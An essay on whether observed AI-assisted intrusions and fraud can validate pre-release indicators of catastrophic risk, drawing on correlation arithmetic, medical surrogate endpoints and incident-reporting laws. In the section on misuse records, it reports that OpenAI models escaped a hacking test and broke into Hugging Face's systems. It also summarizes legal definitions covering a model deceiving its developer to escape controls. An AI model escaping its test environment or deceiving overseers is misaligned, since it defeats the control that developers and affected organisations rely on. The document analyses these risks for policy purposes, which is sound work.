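# Can Observed AI-Assisted Crime and Misuse Validate Indicators of Catastrophic Risk?

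## What does it mean to check a risk indicator against smaller harms?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, and the governments that oversee them, try to judge in advance whether a system could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon or the crippling of a power grid. Because they cannot observe that risk directly, they rely on risk indicators, which are measurements taken before any harm occurs to judge how likely or severe it will be. The results affect how companies release their systems. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes developers' safety policies as nested if-then commitments. If a system's test results cross a threshold that the company has set, the company adds safeguards, limits access to certain users or, at the higher thresholds, may not release the system to the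 public.

The normal way to check a risk indicator is to compare its readings with what happened afterwards. Actuaries who model flood risk, for example, can compare their estimates with flood records. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that AI has no such record, because the catastrophes in question have not occurred. Waiting for them to supply the data would defeat the purpose of having an indicator.

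One way to check an indicator of catastrophic risk is to compare it with smaller harms that already occur. People already use AI systems to break into computers and defraud strangers. Test results meant to indicate catastrophic risk seem more trustworthy if they track these smaller harms, and less so if they don't. This reasoning depends on more assumptions than is obvious at first.

### The basic terms

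A capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do a task that would matter for causing harm. One example is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The AI system has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps that include scouting the network, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. Evaluators score how many of nine milestones it reaches. This score records what the system did during the test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully, and a system can have an ability without displaying it successfully.

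Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, with an AI system than with the other tools they have. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure it as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without it)

People in the comparison group keep their search engines and ordinary software, since real attackers have those too. If novices complete two steps of a network attack on their own and six with an AI system, the ratio U is 3. If they complete none on their own and some with help, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a flag for a new capability. But the ratio doesn't show the starting level. A rise from 1 to 5 successes per 100 attempts and a rise from 15 to 75 both give U = 5 but would mean very different numbers of victims.

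Realized harm is damage that has occurred. A company suffers it when an intruder steals its customer files, but a model that copies dummy files out of a simulated database causes none. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, also separates what a model can do from the harm that results, which depends as well on where the model runs, what the user intends and whether a filter catches the output. Incident counts often combine realized harm with other events. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) acknowledges that its own incident index also includes misuse that companies stopped and allegations in lawsuits.

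An intermediate outcome is a less severe and more frequent event that stands in for a catastrophe when someone checks an indicator. A real AI-assisted intrusion into a company's network could serve as one, as long as it isn't also part of the indicator being checked. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) lists incident reports among its "key risk indicators", next to benchmarks and uplift studies. Including them is sensible when the goal is the best possible estimate, but a modeler who has tuned an estimate to last year's intrusions cannot use the same intrusions to show that the estimate was right.

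### Two links

In a hypothetical case, a group uses an AI system to break into the companies that run a region's power grid, and the region loses electricity for weeks. The outage could well exceed the threshold for catastrophic risk in California's law SB 53, which Jackson and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Before release, the developer had tested the system on The Last Ones. To judge whether the score was a useful warning, we would want to compare scores with outages like this one, but no one has a set of them. Intrusions have occurred, however, and the proposal is to check scores against those as an intermediate step.

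The first link is between the score and the intrusions. Jackson and colleagues call capabilities sources of risk, not risks in themselves. In this example, a high score leads to intrusions only if attackers get the system to cooperate, find it better than what they already use, and beat defenders who may have the same system. Someone then has to notice the intrusion and the AI's part in it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the connection between evaluation results and real-world harm as unsolved.

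Benchmark scores can be too high or too low. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, standardized benchmarks often overstate how useful a system is in real, changing conditions. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a score that was too low. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common class of memory flaws in a cybersecurity benchmark. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding (software that organizes its work and gives it tools), and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could retry. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations establish a lower bound on what a system can do, never an upper bound.

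The second link, from intrusions to the outage, assumes that small and large harms share causes, so that the frequency of small ones is evidence about large ones. This could be called the severity ladder assumption. Its best-known form is the accident triangle of workplace safety, which relates minor injuries to deaths. The assumption is partly plausible for the power grid. Someone who wants to black out a region probably has to steal passwords and move through a network, just like someone who wants customer files. But the saboteur also needs to understand grid equipment and have a reason to destroy rather than steal. A thousand thefts from customer databases may provide very little evidence about whether attackers have that knowledge or motive.

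Both links, from the score to intrusions and from intrusions to blackouts, have to hold. If only the first holds, the score is a decent measure of ordinary computer crime, useful to an insurer but not as a warning of blackouts. If only the second holds, regulators should watch the intrusions themselves and ignore the score.

Some developers try to avoid relying on smaller harms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one whose framework starts from a set of catastrophic outcomes and works backwards through the causal pathways that could produce them. This keeps attention on the events that matter, but the pathways remain conjecture because there is no record of anyone completing one.

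### Ranking, timing and size

A score that "predicts" intrusions might rank AI models correctly by harmfulness, show when harm will start to rise, or estimate the amount of harm. An indicator can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

In a hypothetical example, models A, B and C complete 8, 16 and 24 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, and investigators later trace 20 intrusions to A, 40 to B and 400 to C. The simulation ranks the models correctly by number of intrusions. But a forecaster who had seen only the results for A and B would have estimated 2.5 intrusions per step and predicted 60 from C, when the actual number was almost seven times that. Another forecaster might correctly predict 460 intrusions in total but wrongly attribute most of them to A. Forecasters could also get the ranking or the total right without knowing when the intrusions would happen. C's might begin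 within a month of its release, or only after a year and a half, once somebody has packaged the model into a tool that an ordinary criminal can run.

Ranking is the easiest of the three checks to pass. With three models, random guessing gets the full order right one time in six. Newer models also tend to score higher and may have more users, so sorting the models by release date could give the same order without any testing.

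What an indicator has to get right depends on the decision it informs. Jackson and colleagues argue that for choosing among safeguards, it can be enough if different risk models rank the options in the same order, even when their damage estimates differ widely. For an if-then policy, the score has to cross the threshold early enough to leave time to act before the harm occurs. Applying a legal threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion requires estimating the size of the harm, and Jackson and colleagues think that conservative, upper-bound estimates may be necessary for this.

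The second link makes size even harder to forecast. Turning a forecast of intrusions into a forecast of outages requires knowing how many intrusions occur for each outage, and that ratio cannot be estimated from data because no outages are on record. A ranking of models might still hold for outages if the model that helps most with intrusions also helps most with sabotage, but this is the severity ladder assumption again, and the intrusion data cannot confirm it.

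### Plausibility, performance and observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) offers the clearest way to organize the evidence on misuse. For an AI system X and a malicious use Y, it divides the inquiry into three stages.

At the plausibility stage, researchers test whether X can do Y at all, mostly by red-teaming, in which people act as adversaries and try to get the system to produce the harmful result. One success is enough to show that X can do Y, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt or an added tool might have worked. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem.

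Performance means how reliably and cheaply a system does a task, and how much better it does the task than the alternatives. Kreps and Kriner gathered evidence of effectiveness in a natural setting through a field experiment, in which they sent letters written by humans and by an AI model to 7,132 American state legislators. The legislators' offices answered the AI's letters only a few percent less often. In another study, MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and provide instructions. The result drew attention from policymakers, but without a comparison, the study did not establish whether the chatbot outperformed a search engine.

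The last stage is observed use, which means checking whether people actually use X for Y. Researchers look for the specific application, who is using it and how often. The evidence comes from companies that monitor their users, from journalists and open-source investigators, and from incident databases. Goldstein and Sastry include this stage because expectations about adversaries are so often wrong. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that if the source code for encryption became public, the Soviets would break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide, so even a good test of Soviet skill at breaking into networks would have measured the wrong harm.

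They acknowledge two limits of observed use. Much misuse goes undetected, and if the hidden cases differ systematically from the known ones, collecting more known cases can make the bias worse. The second limit, which they call projection, is that current use of today's system may not carry over to later systems or to actors who have not yet taken an interest.

The framework deliberately covers only the likelihood of misuse and leaves severity to additional research, according to a summary published by CSET, Goldstein's research center at Georgetown University. The full paper does accept that observed cases can inform a judgment of how grave a misuse is. But the three stages concern only the first link, and they don't connect an intrusion to a blackout. They don't fully cover the first link either, since a criminal can use a model to attempt a fraud that has no victim.

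### How much should observed harm count?

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) use the standard division of risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating how severe it will be. They argue that a capability test identifies the hazard but covers only part of the frequency. The rest of the frequency depends on whether attackers adopt the tool, which they will do if it cuts costs, reaches many targets at once, requires little skill or evades defenses. The severity depends on who those attackers are and whether the tool lets them do something new.

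To try this on a concrete case, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 questions of the kind an intruder might ask a chatbot during an attack, and gave them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied at least 90% of the time and correctly answered between a third and a little over half of the questions. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, despite a capability result that looks alarming on its own, because the help sped up known techniques for people who already understood them and did not let one attacker hit many more targets.

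Lukošiūtė and Swanda also warn that a research field can spend a decade on a capability that attackers don't use. They cite adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that make an image classifier go wrong. A 2013 paper that drew attention to these inputs has been cited more than 18,000 times, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda could find no documented case of a malicious actor doing harm in a live system with the mathematically optimized kind that researchers study. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) raises the same concern about fraud, arguing that tests that measure only what models can do may misjudge the risk because they leave out cost, scale and barriers to entry.

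The argument that capability alone is not risk merits acceptance. What Lukošiūtė and Swanda would put in place of the bare test score is less secure. The "moderate" rating is itself a judgment with no count of harms behind it, it concerns models from 2023 and 2024, and by their own account AI-written phishing met several of the conditions for adoption while attackers still seemed slow to take it up.​​​​​​​​​​​​​​

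The opposing worry is that smaller harms may appear too late to serve as a warning. Barnett and Thiergart examine the hope that milder "precursor" capabilities will show up in tests before dangerous ones do. The gap between the two may be shorter than the interval between evaluations, or both may arrive together because the same advance produced them. They are writing about tests, but their reasoning applies even more strongly to observed harm, which comes later than a test result because attackers must first adopt the system, succeed with it and leave traces that someone finds. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a model that pushes an attacker past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm, so they want uplift studies large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting an effect of the size that matters for safety.

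Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider a version of this objection, which is that broad testing may be worth having as an early warning system because nobody can reliably say which capabilities will become threats. They grant that their framework is incomplete but reply that researchers with limited time must still choose what to defend against first. This is a fair answer about research priorities, but it does not settle whether to release a model.

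Researchers can check an indicator against past harms without anyone having to wait for new ones. For example, a developer can hold back a new model because of its test scores while researchers compare the scores of older models with the intrusions that followed their release. It is risky, however, to conclude that a high score was a false alarm because there have been few harms so far. The indicator may have been wrong, but harms may also be few because attackers had not caught up yet, nobody noticed the intrusions, or the high score led the developer to add safeguards that worked, and none of these other explanations counts against the indicator.

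## Does a test that predicts small harms also predict large ones?

Even if higher test scores go with more intrusions, and more intrusions go with a higher risk of a blackout, high scores do not necessarily predict blackouts. Concluding that they do requires a further assumption unless both links are very strong, and a short calculation shows how strong they must be.

### The arithmetic of two links

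A correlation coefficient, written r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It runs from −1, when one always falls as the other rises, through 0 to 1, when they rise in perfect step. Call the indicator X, the small harm Y and the catastrophe Z. If we know how X correlates with Y and how Y correlates with Z, the correlation of X with Z has a floor:

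r(XZ) ≥ r(XY)·r(YZ) − √((1 − r(XY)²)(1 − r(YZ)²))

The proof in *When is correlation transitive* puts X, Y and Z on the same scale, then splits X and Z each into a part that follows Y and a remainder uncorrelated with Y. The correlation of X with Z is then the product of the two known correlations, X with Y and Y with Z, plus a term for how the remainders relate to each other. Data on the two known correlations don't measure that term. The correlation of X with Z is lowest when the remainders are perfectly negatively correlated.

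| r(XY) | r(YZ) | Lowest possible r(XZ) | r(XZ) if the leftovers are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.82 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.15 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

A test score can correlate positively with small harms, and small harms with large ones, without the score correlating positively with large harms. R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* gives the general rule that two positive correlations guarantee a positive third only if their squares add up to more than 1. Two correlations of 0.7, which would be high in most research on human behavior, fall just short. If a score correlated at 0.9 with intrusions, intrusions would still need to correlate at more than 0.44 with blackouts to guarantee a positive correlation between the score and blackouts.

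Langford, Schwertman and Owens found a real example in baseball. Among New York Yankees batters, players with more triples tended to have more base hits, and players with more base hits tended to have more home runs, but players with more triples did not tend to have more home runs. A plausible reason is that triples depend on speed and home runs on strength, so the variation in each that base hits don't explain runs in opposite directions. Something similar could happen with AI if the developers of the highest-scoring models blocked questions about grid equipment but answered the ordinary networking questions that security staff also ask. Those models might then contribute to many thefts but few blackouts.

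The floor is the worst case, and the expected correlation is higher. If X relates to Z only through Y in a linear model, the parts of X and Z that Y doesn't explain are unrelated, and two correlations of 0.7 give a correlation of 0.49 between X and Z. *When is correlation transitive* shows that this product is also the average over all the ways three otherwise arbitrary variables could fit the two known correlations. Two positive links are therefore some evidence of a positive overall relation, but the expected relation is weaker than either link. In this example, an indicator that accounts for half of the variation in intrusions (0.7²) would account for about a quarter of the variation in catastrophic risk (0.49²).

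Applying this to AI is harder than the table suggests. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) explores what such bounds imply for variables investigated in different studies. A check on AI indicators would probably have to combine studies in this way, taking the first correlation from AI misuse and the second from an industry that has had disasters. But the lower bound holds only if both correlations describe the same population, and a correlation from aviation doesn't describe AI-assisted crime. Rare events also limit how high the correlation can be. If Y follows a bell curve and Z is a yes-or-no event that happens in one case out of 100, their correlation cannot exceed about 0.27, however well Y predicts Z. The bound is more useful if Z stands for a graded level of risk, but nobody can observe that directly.

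### The heart drugs

Medicine has worked on this problem longer than any other field, because trials that wait for patients to die are slow. To finish sooner, a trial can use a surrogate endpoint, which is a measurement that replaces the outcome that matters to patients. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from one type of early breast cancer. A fifth of patients have a recurrence or die within about 6 years, but it takes about 13 years for a fifth to die. A trial that counts recurrences as well as deaths can therefore finish in roughly half the time.

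Forecasting harm from a test score requires less evidence than showing that a safeguard reduces it. A clinical trial tests what a treatment causes. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) accepts that a correlation is enough for a prognosis. A developer who uses a capability score only to forecast harm is making a similar kind of prediction, so a correlation is enough there too. But if the developer sees intrusions fall after adding a safeguard and concludes that the risk of catastrophe has also fallen, they are using intrusions as a surrogate endpoint. The best-known case where that reasoning failed is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial.

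In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if the lower chambers of their hearts often produced extra, early beats. The extra beats predicted deaths even after researchers accounted for how well the heart pumped. Certain drugs suppressed the beats, and a portable recorder could confirm it. Since sudden death often comes from a runaway rhythm in the same chambers, suppressing the extra beats seemed a reliable sign that a drug would prevent deaths. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, for dangerous rhythms and for some milder ones with symptoms. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney 1989) reports the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking them by April 1989.

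The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored a trial to find out whether the drugs saved lives. According to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, it began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centers. The patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour and felt few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, on each patient and checked heart recordings to see whether the extra beats subsided. They did in 1,727 of the 2,309 patients who had enrolled by the end of March 1989. Only those patients were then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. This design favored the drugs, because everyone who received one had already responded to treatment.

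After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) puts the relative risk of death at 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. Deaths from abnormal rhythms and nonfatal cardiac arrests, the very events that the drugs should have prevented, numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. Journal Watch, summarizing the final analysis, gives 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. (Fleming and Powers write that the drugs tripled the death rate, which is somewhat more than the trial found.)

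Nonfatal problems, such as fainting and repeat heart attacks, didn't reveal the danger either. They were about equally common in both groups, so someone who compared only those would have thought the drugs harmless. The surrogate could also miss a drug's benefits. Maloney notes that beta blockers, another class of heart drug, improved survival in such patients, apparently for reasons unrelated to the extra beats. A trial that counted only extra beats might therefore have rejected beta blockers, as well as approving the drugs that killed people.

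### What Prentice required

In the same year, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a valid surrogate. As *Informed decision‐making* quotes it, a test of whether the treatment has no effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it has no effect on the true outcome. Researchers usually check this through four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* sets out in plain terms. With X for the treatment, Y for the surrogate and Z for the true outcome, they are:

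1. X affects Z.
2. X affects Y.
3. Y and Z correlate.
4. Once we know Y, X tells us nothing more about Z. In symbols, P(Z | X, Y) = P(Z | Y).

Conditions 1 and 2 require a trial that measures both outcomes. Condition 3 is the correlation that cardiologists already had. Condition 4 is the hardest to meet, because the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. For the heart drugs, patients with equally regular heartbeats would have had to die at the same rate whether or not they were taking a drug. For AI, two models that each led to 40 intrusions would have to carry the same risk of a blackout, whatever their test scores. The condition would fail if only one of them could also provide detailed information about grid equipment.

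*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One reason is that researchers typically check condition 4 by adjusting for the surrogate and seeing whether the treatment's remaining effect becomes statistically insignificant, which may happen in a small trial simply because few patients died. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* gives this lack of statistical power as a main reason why one trial could rarely settle the question. Fleming and Powers consider arguing for condition 4 from biology instead, but they think researchers rarely have the necessary knowledge of the disease's main pathways, how much of the drug's intended effect the surrogate captures, and any unintended effects that matter.

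### When two good links make a bad whole

A treatment can harm patients overall even if it improves a surrogate end point and improving that end point helps patients. *Criteria for surrogate end points* named this the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that knowing both effects are causal and positive doesn't rule it out.

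A side effect is enough to produce the paradox. In the heart trial, about 30 of every 1,000 placebo patients died, compared with about 77 of every 1,000 on the drugs. Suppose suppressing irregular heartbeats saved 10 lives per 1,000. The drugs would then have had to kill 57 per 1,000 in some other way to produce those totals. Fleming and Powers think unintended effects of this kind are the likely explanation, although the investigators could not identify the mechanism. Nobody knows whether suppressing the irregular beats did any good. If it didn't, the trial is an example of a misleading correlation and not of the paradox in its strict causal form.

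The paradox can also arise with no side effect, if the treatment helps some people and harms others. Suppose a developer introduces an identity check. Amateurs give up, and their intrusions fall from 60 a year to none. Skilled groups switch to an unmonitored model, and their intrusions rise from 10 a year to 20. The total falls from 70 to 20, which looks like an improvement, but if only skilled groups can black out a region, the number of intrusions that could cause a regional blackout has doubled.

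*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists one set of conditions, from Parast and colleagues, that excludes the paradox. Better surrogate values must go with better outcomes, the treatment must shift the whole distribution of surrogate values in the good direction, and among patients with the same surrogate value, those on the treatment must do at least as well as the others. Unlike Prentice's condition 4, the last condition allows the treatment to have benefits that the surrogate misses, as long as it has no net harm that the surrogate misses. This is more reasonable, but checking it still requires data on the final outcome.

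### Validation across many trials

Since a single trial is so weak a test, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues developed a method that uses many. Researchers collect randomized trials that measured both the surrogate and the final outcome, and plot each trial as one point. The horizontal position is the treatment's effect on the surrogate, and the vertical position is its effect on the final outcome. They then fit a line:

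effect on Z = a + b × (effect on Y) + error

R² is the share of the variation in effects on Z that the line accounts for. If it is high, researchers can measure Y alone in a future trial and use the line to predict the effect on Z. Buyse and colleagues distinguish this trial-level relation from the patient-level one, which is only that patients with better surrogate values live longer.

A measure can predict which patients will do well without predicting which treatments will help them. Some breast cancer patients take drugs before surgery, and in some of them the removed tissue contains no remaining cancer. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those patients had relapses and similar setbacks at less than half the rate of the others. But the trial-level R² was only 0.03, so a treatment's effect on the share of patients with no remaining cancer barely predicted its effect on setbacks. A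 different surrogate, survival without recurrence after surgery in the type of breast cancer mentioned earlier, had an R² of 0.85 with overall survival across 8 trials with 21,480 patients.

Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a patient-level relation may fail to carry over. The treatment may act on survival directly, as the heart drugs probably did. Healthier patients may do well on both measures whatever the treatment. Doctors also switch patients to a more aggressive therapy if the surrogate looks bad, which may save the patient and erase the link between the surrogate and survival. Buyse and colleagues consider this last reason arguably the most important, and it seems especially relevant to AI. Many small intrusions lead companies to fix their networks and developers to tighten access, which may prevent the large attack that the small ones would otherwise have predicted.

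Even a strong relation between a surrogate measure and the outcome it stands in for can weaken over time. In an analysis of 10 older trials in advanced colorectal cancer, survival without progression had a trial-level R² of 0.98 with overall survival. Patients in those trials had few options after their first treatment failed. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46. Regulators set strict standards for surrogates partly for such reasons. According to *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis*, Germany's health technology institute counts a surrogate as valid only if the lower confidence limit of the trial-level correlation exceeds 0.85.

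All of this requires the final outcome to occur often. In a version of the plot for AI, each point might represent a safeguard, showing its effect on intrusions and its effect on blackouts. With no blackouts on record, every point would sit at the same height, so the plot couldn't show whether effects on intrusions predict effects on blackouts. The lack of blackouts wouldn't show that the risk is low, either. If 30 models came out and none led to a blackout, the record would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a risk of almost 10% for each model.

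Medical regulators sometimes accept a surrogate without this validation. The FDA accepts the disappearance of breast cancer before surgery as grounds for accelerated approval, despite the R² of 0.03, because it considers the measure reasonably likely to predict long-term benefit. But the manufacturer has to show that benefit to get full approval. A developer who relies on intrusion counts can make the same provisional judgment, but has no acceptable way to run the trial that would confirm it.

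A good surrogate can still disagree with the final outcome in some trials, however. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* reports that simulated cancer screening trials had, on average, a 76% chance of detecting an effect on advanced cancers but only a 37% chance of detecting one on deaths. A good surrogate will therefore often show a clear effect in a trial that finds no clear effect on deaths. The heart trial was stronger evidence against its surrogate because deaths clearly rose.

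### Why viral load works

Some surrogates have proved reliable. Doctors treating HIV measure viral load, the amount of the virus's genetic material in the blood. The FDA came to accept it as evidence for full approval of new HIV drugs after a meeting of advisers in July 1997. Murray, Elashoff and colleagues had compared how far and for how long drugs lowered viral load with how patients' disease progressed (*The use of plasma HIV RNA as a study endpoint*, 1999). The FDA's *Guidance for Industry* cites analyses of more than 5,000 patients in multiple trials, in which early falls in viral load were associated with a lower risk of illness and death. This was true across different starting viral loads, treatment histories and drug regimens.

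There is also a causal reason to expect this. Murray's *Salvage Studies 4.0*, a later presentation, places HIV replication in the chain of events that produces the disease, so a drug that stops replication acts on the cause. By contrast, pregnant women with HIV who have low counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to pass the virus to their babies, but Fleming and Powers explain that raising the count with an immune-boosting drug late in pregnancy would not protect the baby, because the viral load drives both the cell count and the infection. Even for viral load, they class large, lasting reductions as only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, and only in some treatment settings.

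The case for viral load rested on its known causal role and on trials that measured the virus in many patients who fell ill or died. For intrusions, researchers can investigate only the causal role.

A measure that predicts one kind of harm may not predict another. Blood pressure is among the best-supported surrogate measures in medicine, and Fleming and Powers report that its validation drew on randomized trials with about 500,000 patients and treated each class of drug separately. Changes in blood pressure predicted strokes very well, heart attacks less well and heart failure poorly. Similarly, computer intrusions could be a fair guide to the risk of attacks on power grids but useless for predicting the risk from biological weapons.

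A measurement that predicts outcomes under one treatment may not predict them under another. Lowering "bad" cholesterol with statins prevents heart disease, and the developers of torcetrapib, a drug of a new class, relied on cholesterol measurements too. Adding torcetrapib to a statin improved patients' cholesterol further, but more of them died than patients taking a statin alone, possibly because torcetrapib also raised blood pressure. Similarly, if intrusions predicted larger attacks while people used chatbots for advice, they could stop doing so once AI agents carry out the intrusions themselves.

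## What do the records of AI misuse count, and what do they miss?

To check whether a test score predicts smaller harms, researchers need a count of those harms for each AI system, but nobody keeps one. Organizations keep records for their own purposes, such as banning abusive customers, repairing a hacked network or prosecuting a fraud, and each notices a different part of what happened.

### Who can see the AI, and who can see the damage

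A developer that runs a model on its own servers can read users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google search this traffic for misuse, ban accounts and publish reports on some of the accounts they ban. Developers mostly can't see what users do with the output afterwards. If someone gets a chatbot to write a program that steals passwords, the developer may never learn whether the program worked or whose passwords it stole.

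Security firms investigate after an attack, when a company that has found an intruder in its network hires them to work out how the intruder got in and what they took. Investigators can examine the machines and any software the intruder left behind, but a password stealer written by a model can look much like one written by a person. They also see only the break-ins that victims noticed and called them about.

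The police depend on victims too. Someone who reports a fraud can say how much money they lost and what the caller told them, but usually not whether software generated the caller's voice. Many victims never report the crime because they are embarrassed or don't expect to get the money back. Victim surveys reach some of them by asking a random sample of people about crimes they have suffered. Because the sample size is known, a survey can give a rate as well as a count. But surveys work badly for rare crimes. If a type of AI-assisted fraud hits one person in 10,000 each year, a survey of 20,000 people will find about two victims, and those two may not know that the criminal used AI.

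Public incident databases rely heavily on press coverage, so they record a politician's cloned voice but usually miss a theft from a small business. One entry can cover a single victim or thousands.

Counting the harm done with AI requires knowing both that AI was used and what damage resulted, but the developer tends to know only the first and the victim only the second. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a case where both became public. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from its own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking skills. This was a testing accident, not criminal misuse, but it shows how much the record can depend on the developer. If a criminal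 had run an openly downloadable model on a private computer, no company could have revealed that its model was behind the attack.

### Reports that the law requires

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. These laws require developers to report damage, so they could in principle fill gaps in the records, but so far they have produced very little for researchers to count.

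The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). According to DLA Piper (2025), an incident is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, and a large theft might be too, but DLA Piper adds that the law leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

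The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Some of them asked how developers monitor models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office, was reportable, but that the law may not cover future incidents. OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", according to a Commission spokesperson cited in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

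California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Developers of the largest models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The definitions in CounselStack's copy of the statute cover four kinds of event:

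- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training has set), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

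Ordinary frauds and intrusions fall outside all four. Even the hypothetical blackout might not qualify, because the statute counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. The definition could therefore exclude a billion-dollar outage that people caused with an AI system's advice.

Arnold and Llerena point out that New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents identically. They doubt that even the Hugging Face breach met the definition, and they expect most incidents to go unreported. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) view SB 53 more favorably, as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but they agree that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Even with better compliance, these state reports would not be a good check on risk indicators,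 because most of the incidents these laws cover are too severe and too rare to serve as intermediate outcomes. The EU's lower threshold is more promising for this purpose.

The public also cannot obtain California's incident reports through records requests, and lawmakers' copies may be redacted (CalMatters, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized, aggregated summary every year, starting on January 1, 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, shows none filed yet.

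New York's RAISE Act has produced no reports either, because it takes effect only on that same date, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which predates the final amendment, says that developers must report incidents within 72 hours and that a new state office is expected to publish annual reports on AI safety risks. The incident reports may contain little detail. IRMI, a publisher on risk management, lists the required items as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. A researcher would also want to know how many people were harmed and how much the model contributed.

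### What 832 banned accounts contain

Developers' own reports are much more detailed. Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts. The team summarized what each account did, picked out the attack techniques in the summary, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that security professionals use to describe attacks. ATT&CK groups techniques under 14 tactics, such as scouting a target or evading its defenses. The team identified 13,873 actions across the accounts, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

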